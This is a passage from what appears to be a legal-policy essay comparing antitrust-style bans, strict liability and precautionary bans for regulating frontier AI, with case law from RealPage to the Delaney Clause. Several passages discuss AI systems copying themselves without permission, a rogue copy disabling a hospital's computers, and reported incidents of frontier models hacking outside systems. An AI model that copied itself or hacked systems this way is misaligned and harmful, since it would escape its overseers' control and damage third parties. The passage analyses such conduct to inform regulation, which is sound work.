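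These judges disagreed more about whether the landlords had an agreement than about harm. If each landlord decides alone to buy the same software, there may be no agreement between them. The Biden administration argued that competitors break the per se rule when they knowingly pool confidential data in an algorithm, rely on it to set their prices and expect their rivals to do the same. ITIF objects that following an algorithm's recommendations, even closely, does not prove an agreement. Later rulings have depended heavily on what each complaint alleged. *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims* (Vickers, 2026) reports that Kentucky's claims against RealPage and a group of landlords survived a motion to dismiss in February 2026. Kentucky alleges a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of with each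 other. A federal judge in New Jersey let most of that state's antitrust case go ahead because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage, according to *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026).

But the defendants won the most important appeal so far, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests had sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. A federal court in Nevada rejected both their claim of a per se conspiracy between the hotels and their alternative claim that each hotel's software licence was an unreasonable restraint (Inside Class Actions, 2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed in August 2025. It refused to accept that competitors' use of one supplier, "when followed by higher prices", was enough to require review under the rule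 of reason (opinion quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2025).

The guests therefore lost before any court had examined whether the software raised prices. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, argued that the ruling created a class of agreements exempt even from the rule of reason, contrary to a 1918 Supreme Court precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The ruling remains binding within the Ninth Circuit but does not bind courts elsewhere.

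RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. According to the department, RealPage generally may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease, and it may not make its existing models' predictions more local than a state. The department based these limits on the facts of the rental industry, including the usual 12-month lease. Years of argument about the software's effects thus ended in something like a list of forbidden acts, with an outside monitor to check compliance.

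A judge had approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage by May 19, 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It does not bind the states that sued alongside the federal government, and in early October *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reported that a court had just refused to dismiss their case. Later that month the Tennessee court approved the tenants' settlements, worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A count of court decisions would miss these settlements, in which defendants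 facing a rule-of-reason claim agreed to pay a large sum without losing at trial.

Two state legislatures acted while the courts were still divided. A New York law of October 2025 forbids landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from two or more owners, if they know what the software does or recklessly disregard it. The enforcer does not have to prove that rents rose. The law's definition covers historical as well as current data, so it may forbid some software that the federal settlement allows.

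California's Assembly Bill 325, also signed that month, applies to every industry but forbids less than New York's law. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's price. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent pricing, so their complaints are harder to dismiss at the outset. The bill mainly makes it easier to bring a claim about an agreement, whereas New York's law removed the need to prove an effect.

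### Banning AI conduct without a long record

Most of the AI conduct that legislators want to ban would not qualify for a per se rule in court. Judges had seen many cartels before *Socony-Vacuum*, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems copying themselves without permission. This kind of inexperience has made courts cautious about new technology. In the 2001 *Microsoft* case, a federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to software bundling because it found "no close parallel in prior antitrust cases".

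Supporters of AI bans can reply that courts need experience because they see only the disputes that people bring, usually after the event, and rely largely on the parties' evidence. A legislature can hold hearings, commission research and act on a forecast. New York banned a use of rent software about three years after the first tenants sued, without waiting for a court to decide whether the software had raised rents. Kovacic wants antitrust agencies to investigate more on the courts' behalf, through research, public consultations and guidelines.

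Research cannot fully replace experience. A developer can test in a sealed environment whether a model is able to copy itself, but legislators still won't know how often copying would cause harm in the world. Judges learned how often cartels cause harm over decades of cases. Waiting for such knowledge is riskier where the harm might be irreversible than it was in antitrust, where the harm was mostly financial and courts can make a cartel's members pay three times the damage they caused.

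The second question in *BMI*, whether the conduct has a legitimate justification, may be more useful than the first for new technology, because legislators can ask what an act is good for before they know how often it does damage. William Howard Taft, then a judge, drew a similar distinction in 1898 between agreements whose only purpose was to restrain competition and agreements that restrained it as part of some useful project. It is hard to think of a benefit that requires an AI system to copy itself without anyone's permission, since a researcher who wants to study copying can authorise it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable systems, could speed up useful research as well as create danger, so on this reasoning it is a better candidate for case-by-case review.

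Legislators would also have to be ready to reverse their bans. The Supreme Court took ten years to undo its 1967 ban on dealers' territories and almost a century to undo its ban on minimum resale prices, even with dozens of cases to learn from. Kovacic recommends regular public reviews of what belongs in the per se category, because courts and agencies that lose faith in a ban tend to weaken it quietly.

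### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

The per se rule could also condemn an agreement meant to make AI safer. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it expected Anthropic to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that such a pause would be an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output like price-fixing, and under the per se rule they would not consider the reason for the pause.

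The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that other developers be told and stop work on similar models, and that everyone resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, the risk is considerable. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. The fourth version, a pause required by law, would not violate antitrust law.

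A voluntary pause is unlikely to last if each company fears that the others will carry on. Commitments, inspections and penalties would reassure them, but as Felstead notes, these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The companies could ask for the rule of reason instead. In the college football case, the Supreme Court recognised that courts' inexperience with an arrangement can be a reason not to apply the per se rule, and no court has dealt with a pause triggered by safety tests. For disputed agreements, Kovacic suggests asking whether the companies told their customers about the plan. Members of a price cartel hide it, whereas AI developers could publish the tests that would start a pause and the conditions that would end it. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes instead that a professional body adopt an ethics code forbidding its members to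 build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient towards professional rules, but the paper says such a code should not directly affect output, and a code that stopped companies from building models might well do so.

An agreement between AI developers to pause might be illegal even if a court judged it under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The rule of reason weighs effects on competition, so a court may reject the argument that competition itself is too dangerous, however strong the evidence. Case-by-case review can therefore forbid useful conduct too, if the law does not recognise the benefit. Felstead thinks a court might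 be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

A safe harbour could reduce that uncertainty. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, urged them in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* to protect joint research, safety testing and technical standards for AI. He argues that mistaken enforcement is especially harmful in new industries, because it may keep products from ever appearing. But his safe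 harbours would exclude "naked" agreements on output, so they might protect a shared safety test but not an agreement to stop work when a model failed it. Agency guidance also would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Congress could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research contracts, and companies that notify the government face only actual rather than triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger, have a time limit and are open to review. These conditions matter because the leading developers would gain most from a cartel and could use a pause to protect their lead over smaller rivals or to save money. Felstead opposes giving them any general exemption from antitrust law.

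Antitrust law may forbid AI companies to arrange a coordinated pause themselves. An outright statutory ban on continuing past specified capability thresholds would largely remove this problem, because companies that stop to obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

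## Strict liability: no proof of fault, but proof of harm

Under strict liability, a company, like the German car holder, may carry on with a dangerous activity as long as it pays for the harm that results. People often mistake this for a kind of ban. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, as they would in a negligence case, but they must still prove harm and its cause. A regulator enforcing an outright ban doesn't have to prove either.

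The confusion arises partly because criminal lawyers use the same term for offences such as speeding. In *Harrow London Borough Council v. Shah* (1999), an English court held that the owners of a newsagent's had committed an offence when their employee sold a lottery ticket to a 13-year-old, even though the employee had reasonably believed the boy was at least 16. The prosecutor did not have to prove that the ticket harmed the boy, so the offence worked as a ban. A law that fined developers whenever a model copied itself without permission, whatever they had intended, would also create a strict-liability offence. Civil strict liability would instead make developers pay for the harm the copy caused, such as disabling a hospital's computers.

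### From a burst reservoir to abnormally dangerous activities

In 1860 a new reservoir in Lancashire burst into disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. John Rylands, the mill owner who commissioned the reservoir, had hired competent engineers and did not know about the shafts. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made him pay anyway. The case established that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage, unless bringing it there is a natural use of the land.

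American courts developed the idea into a doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting with explosives is the standard example. The American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise the law for judges but do not bind them, give two versions of the test. The 1977 version lists six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and how much it benefits the community. The 2010 version has only two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

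Both conditions are open to argument for frontier AI. If better testing or security would remove most of the danger, a court may decide that negligence law is enough. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), when it refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because care could have prevented the leak. As for common use, only a few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The Restatement's commentary treats the distribution of electricity as common because wires run to most buildings, even where one company owns them all.

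A legislature can impose strict liability for an activity by declaring it abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for US states, does this for the development, training and release of frontier models. Developers would be liable without fault, and could not argue in their defense that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. But the victim would still have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm and that the harm was catastrophic, which could mean 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Existing law would still govern smaller accidents.

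### What strict liability changes in a developer's decisions

The economic case for strict liability comes largely from Shavell, whose *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separates a company's decision about how careful to be each time it does something risky from its decision about how often to do it. Negligence law mainly affects the first decision. A company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how often to take the risk.

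Suppose each new deployment of an AI agent earns a developer $3 million but, even with every reasonable precaution, imposes an expected loss of $4 million on strangers. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions isn't liable, so it keeps the $3 million and continues deploying agents, at an expected net loss to society of $1 million each time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $4 million per deployment, so it stops. A court could in theory find the deployment itself negligent, but courts seldom have the information to judge how much of an activity is too much.

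Strict liability also requires less of officials. The case-by-case review that Katsoulacos and Ulph modelled depends on how well an agency can tell harmful acts from harmless ones. Under strict liability, the developer has to make that judgement, and it usually knows more about its own models than anyone else. If it finds a cheap precaution that no regulator has heard of, it has a reason to use it, whereas under negligence it would gain little from a precaution that no court would think to require.

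These results hold for accidents that only the injurer can prevent. If a hospital can protect itself cheaply by keeping backups, full compensation weakens its reason to do so, so strict liability usually lets the injurer raise the victim's own carelessness as a defence. The results also depend on the injurer paying for all the harm it does.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million, and a developer that had to bear all of it would spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, a tenth of society's. A start-up worth $1 billion would have an expected loss of only $100,000.

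Shavell analyses this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a precaution costs $8 million and halves the risk, saving society $50 million in expected harm. The precaution is worth taking, but under strict liability a judgment-proof developer would save only $5 million of its own money, so it would not take the precaution.

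Negligence can do better than strict liability here. If courts would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that buys it owes nothing after an accident, so it spends $8 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for accidents that the precaution fails to prevent. The advantage is narrow, and it disappears if the precaution costs more than $10 million or if victims cannot find out that the developer left it out. The Future of Life Institute supports strict liability partly because, it argues, victims cannot prove negligence inside a laboratory.

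The developer may also avoid being sued. If victims have a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the right company, its expected loss under strict liability falls again, to $5 million. Spreading the harm thinly over millions of people also lowers the expected loss, because few of them will find a lawsuit worth the trouble. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gives inability to pay and the chance of not being sued as the two main reasons to regulate safety directly instead of relying on liability.

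### Insurance, near misses and the nuclear precedent

The simplest fix is to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers. If the developer in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, $200 billion would be available to pay for a disaster, and the expected payment would be $20 million. Halving the risk would then save $10 million, so the developer would take the $8 million precaution, provided the insurer cut the premium to match.

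That proviso is difficult to satisfy. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. Charging every developer the same premium makes the problem worse, because developers then gain nothing from taking care. Insurers can also run out of money. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, which is less than the harm in the example. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would therefore effectively ban any model that needed it. Some supporters of compulsory insurance would accept that result, because they think nobody should run a risk that no one will insure.

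In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because no court can make a company pay for one that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. A dangerous system may first cause a smaller accident of a similar kind. Weil would let the victims of that accident claim punitive damages, meaning damages beyond their own loss, to reflect the larger, uninsurable risk the developer took.

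In the example, the developer ignores $90 million of the expected harm. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that reveals the same danger, punitive damages of $9 billion would make up the difference, because a hundredth of $9 billion is $90 million. The developer can afford that. If the chance of a near miss were less than about 1 in 1,100, the award would have to exceed everything the developer owned, and the method would fail.

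Possible near misses have already happened. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) mentions several cases in which developers disclosed that their frontier models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. A court using Weil's method would have to decide whether such an incident shows a risk of catastrophe or only a fault that has since been fixed, and then estimate how likely the catastrophe was. A legislature choosing between a ban and a standard doesn't know that probability either. The method could also encourage developers to suppress or hide small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

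American law would also be an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. If the near miss had done $10 million of damage, an award of $9 billion would be 900 times the loss. The Court did uphold a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But since *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's calculation mostly concerns those people.

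American nuclear law takes a third approach. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. After a sufficiently serious accident, an operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

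The arrangement gives victims money they can count on, but it does little to encourage caution. With liability capped at $16 billion, the expected payment in the example falls from $10 million to $1.6 million, and most of that would come from other companies. Because operators share the bill, they have a reason to watch one another, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. But the law relies mainly on a federal regulator that licenses reactors for safety, and a legislature that copied the cap without the regulator would subsidise the risk.

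Removing the cap on liability does not solve the problem either. Japan makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion. The operator, TEPCO, could not pay, so the Japanese state lent it the money and took control of the company.

### Europe's revised product law

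The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products, not for dangerous activities. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An AI model could therefore cause harm without its developer being liable, if the model was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

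The directive makes both the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. This could be a large exception for AI models, because their abilities sometimes surprise their developers.

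Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a rogue copy disabled a hospital's computers, an injured patient could sue the developer, but the hospital could not recover its own losses this way. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so much of the damage from a large cyberattack would fall outside it.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of these gaps, but withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, so the proposal was not strict liability, though some accounts describe it that way. Once they had proved fault, a court could have presumed that it caused the AI system's harmful output. Claims that the product law does not cover still fall under national law, which differs by country.

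### What American bills would require

In the United States, some people who oppose most other AI regulation support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that there are few precedents on who must pay when an agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and Weil told reporters that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it "and yet no one could be liable under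 current law".

Several bills would change this, but few of them propose strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft of October 2026, comes closest. Stanciuc describes it as making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents. Roll Call reported that when Hawley announced it on 29 September 2026, he said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness would be harder to prove than negligence. At a Senate hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

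The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. A business that only uses an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment. Suits over earlier harm would therefore be covered, which might help victims but could not deter conduct that had already occurred.

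| Law or proposal | What a claimant must prove besides harm and its cause |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | That the harm was catastrophic |
| CLAIM Act draft | Nothing about the developer's care |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, which the court may presume |
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, a lack of reasonable care, an inadequate warning or a broken warranty, depending on the claim |
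| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Recklessness, as Hawley described it |

The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A developer could not defend itself by saying that it never meant the model to attack anyone. Such a law imposes strict liability only if reasonable care is not a defence. A separate Senate draft, which Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would base liability on fault by placing a duty of care on AI companies.

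State legislatures are just as divided. Bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere would treat AI as a product, while bills in other states would protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Meanwhile, courts have begun to apply existing product law to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

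Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed nearly the opposite of strict liability. It would shield developers from lawsuits if they published information about their models (VentureBeat, 2025). ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that a company can be more open about its practices when it does not fear lawsuits. Strict liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about the ones they have had. A shield makes it easier for them to disclose accidents but weakens their incentive to prevent them.

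### Innovation, open models and the problem of cause

Critics say liability would slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back the industry and the economy. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Supporters can answer that strict liability forbids nothing and that a developer whose models do no harm pays nothing. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors make a version of this point in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, saying that the bill prescribes no steps companies must take in developing AI.

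More precisely, the objection is that a developer pays for all the harm its models do but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the deployment that earned $3 million and caused $4 million of expected harm also brought $5 million of benefits to people who never paid for it, such as patients helped by faster medical research. Society would be $4 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would still stop. The government could pay for such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, instead of leaving strangers to bear the harm. But it would then have to measure the benefits, which is no easier than measuring risk.

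Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a harder problem because the developer cannot see what people do with its model, cannot withdraw it and may earn nothing from it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that released weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants caused. Critics fear that only the largest companies could bear this risk and that the rest would keep their models closed. Supporters reply that a developer should weigh the danger when it publishes the model, because that is its last chance to control it. The bill exempts universities and applies only to developers that have used a very large amount of computing power. Europe's directive excludes free, open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

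Neither approach does much about foreign models. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, but having an agent does not guarantee that the developer will pay. If only American companies bore the cost of liability, some users would switch to foreign models and the danger would remain.

Causation may be the most serious difficulty, because victims must still prove it under strict liability. If criminals use a model to help them break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to show that they would have failed without the model's help, which is hard if the same advice was available elsewhere. When an AI agent acts on its own, nobody may be able to work out why it acted as it did. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

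Lawmakers can relax the proof required. Besides the presumptions in Europe's directive, the AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect without evidence of a specific one, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply this rule to every developer that contributed to a model. Joint and several liability would also help when a small company can't pay, since its victims could collect from the large company whose model it had adapted.

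These measures help only once the victim knows which model was involved. If a system had copied itself across servers in several countries and changed along the way, the victim might be unable to identify it, and the developer would face little risk of being held strictly liable. A regulator enforcing a ban on unauthorised copying could bring a case based on the developer's own records of the first copy, before anyone had been hurt.

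## Precautionary bans and what happened to them

Laws that restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it is harmful usually rest on the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit, contains the weak form: where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, contains the strong form. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and says that the activity's promoter should bear the burden of proof. Lianos writes in *Synthetic futures and competition law* that uncertainty does not normally excuse inaction under the weak form, while the strong form requires regulators to act once a threat passes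 some minimum level.

Both forms shift the burden of proof towards the developer, but by different amounts. Suppose a developer wants to let an AI system copy itself onto new servers. Under an ordinary harm-based standard, the regulator must show that the copying is dangerous, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer may go ahead. The weak form lets the regulator intervene on credible but incomplete evidence of danger. The strong form requires the developer to show that the copying is safe, so the developer may not go ahead if the evidence is balanced or there is none. Most countries regulate new medicines this way. When people know little about an activity, whether it goes ahead depends largely on who must prove what.

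### The case against strong precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction carry risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. An agency that holds back a drug until it has better evidence leaves patients untreated in the meantime. A rule that requires proof of safety for anything that might do harm would therefore block bans as well. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially familiar ones.

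Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that a sensible version applies only to threats with some evidence behind them, and that it applies to the precaution itself as well. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Lianos cites, says that a precaution should be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat. This answers much of Sunstein's objection, but a regulator who has to compare the plausibility and severity of several threats is doing something close to the cost-benefit analysis that strong precaution was supposed to replace.

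Sunstein kept a narrower principle for irreversible and catastrophic harm. He argued that society should be willing to give something up to keep its options open while it learns more, if a loss would be permanent. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, regulators may sometimes follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose, with invented figures, that permitting a new kind of AI system would bring a benefit of 100 if the system is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, while a ban would bring 0 either way. A regulator using maximin would choose the ban, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −1,000. A regulator who knew the probabilities and compared average outcomes would choose the ban only if the chance of danger were above 1 in 11. The regulator using maximin would choose it however small that chance was,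 even if a safe system brought a benefit of 1,000,000.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by the maximin rule. A New Yorker offered a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash. John Rawls, the philosopher best known for using the rule, had already limited it to unusual situations. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and be hardly able to accept the possible bad outcomes of the other options. The New Yorker meets only the last of these conditions. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed in 2006 that these conditions should define when precaution is justified, and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, not merely imagined.

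In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but accepts that it can make sense when probabilities are unknown. The rule is harder to apply when avoiding the worst case also means giving up a "miracle", Sunstein's term for a very large gain whose probability is also unknown. If the AI system in the example might prevent a pandemic that would cost 1,000, banning it and permitting it have equally bad worst outcomes, and maximin no longer favours either.

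Maximin also requires a list of possible outcomes. Lianos distinguishes risk, where people know the outcomes and their probabilities; uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes; and ignorance, where they cannot list the outcomes. Maximin suits uncertainty, but a regulator in ignorance cannot be sure that the worst case on the list is the worst there is.

### A dye with a cancer risk of one in 19 billion

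The Delaney Clause, added to American food law in 1958, is one of the purest precautionary bans. It forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may judge whether an animal test is appropriate and what it shows, but once it finds that a dye causes cancer, it must ban it.

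The hardest case under the clause was the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The previous year, the FDA had approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed authority to ignore any below one in a million. The court quoted an industry estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk if the peanut contains as much of a natural mould toxin as the FDA allows.

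If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had used the orange dye for life, the panel's figure implies about a 1 in 80 chance of a single extra cancer. For the red dye, it implies up to 27 extra cancers, which some people would not call trivial. The court accepted that both risks were trivial but ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. It also rejected the FDA's argument that a dye posing a trivial risk to humans did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, which it saw as a way around the statute.

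Sunstein's objection applies to this law, and the court noticed the problem. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a poisonous but non-carcinogenic dye with a one-in-10-million risk, because the law demands zero risk only for cancer. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

Even so, they thought an absolute rule understandable. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, had testified that no one knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer. Voters feared cancer, and Delaney said that colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". The situation comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions for maximin: unknown probabilities, a terrible outcome to avoid, and little to lose by being careful. Congress could also amend the law if the science changed.

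The cosmetics industry told the court that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces. The clause therefore put more products at risk of a ban every year, although its wording hadn't changed. Some of those products mattered more than cosmetics. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, the only artificial sweetener then on the American market, and Congress stopped the ban within months. Researchers later found that saccharin caused tumours through a mechanism specific to rats, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

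The clause caused similar trouble with pesticides. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that the clause could keep a new, safer pesticide off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. After a court ruled that the clause had to be read literally for pesticides too, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the clause and required "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. The Delaney Clause still covers colours and other food additives, although newspapers reported its end, which the lawyer Jim Turner disputed.

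In January 2025, the FDA revoked approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured food dye, under the Delaney Clause, which bans colour additives found to cause cancer in humans or animals. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA said that the hormonal mechanism responsible does not occur in humans and that the evidence did not show a danger to people, but that the law required it to revoke approval. The FDA gave food makers until January 2027 to stop using the dye and makers of swallowed medicines until January 2028.

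The FDA had banned the same dye in cosmetics in 1990, on the same kind of evidence, but left it in food for another 35 years. It acted in 2025 only after consumer groups petitioned. So an agency can have a great deal of discretion over when to apply a ban, even if the law dictates its decision.

### Two asbestos bans, 35 years apart

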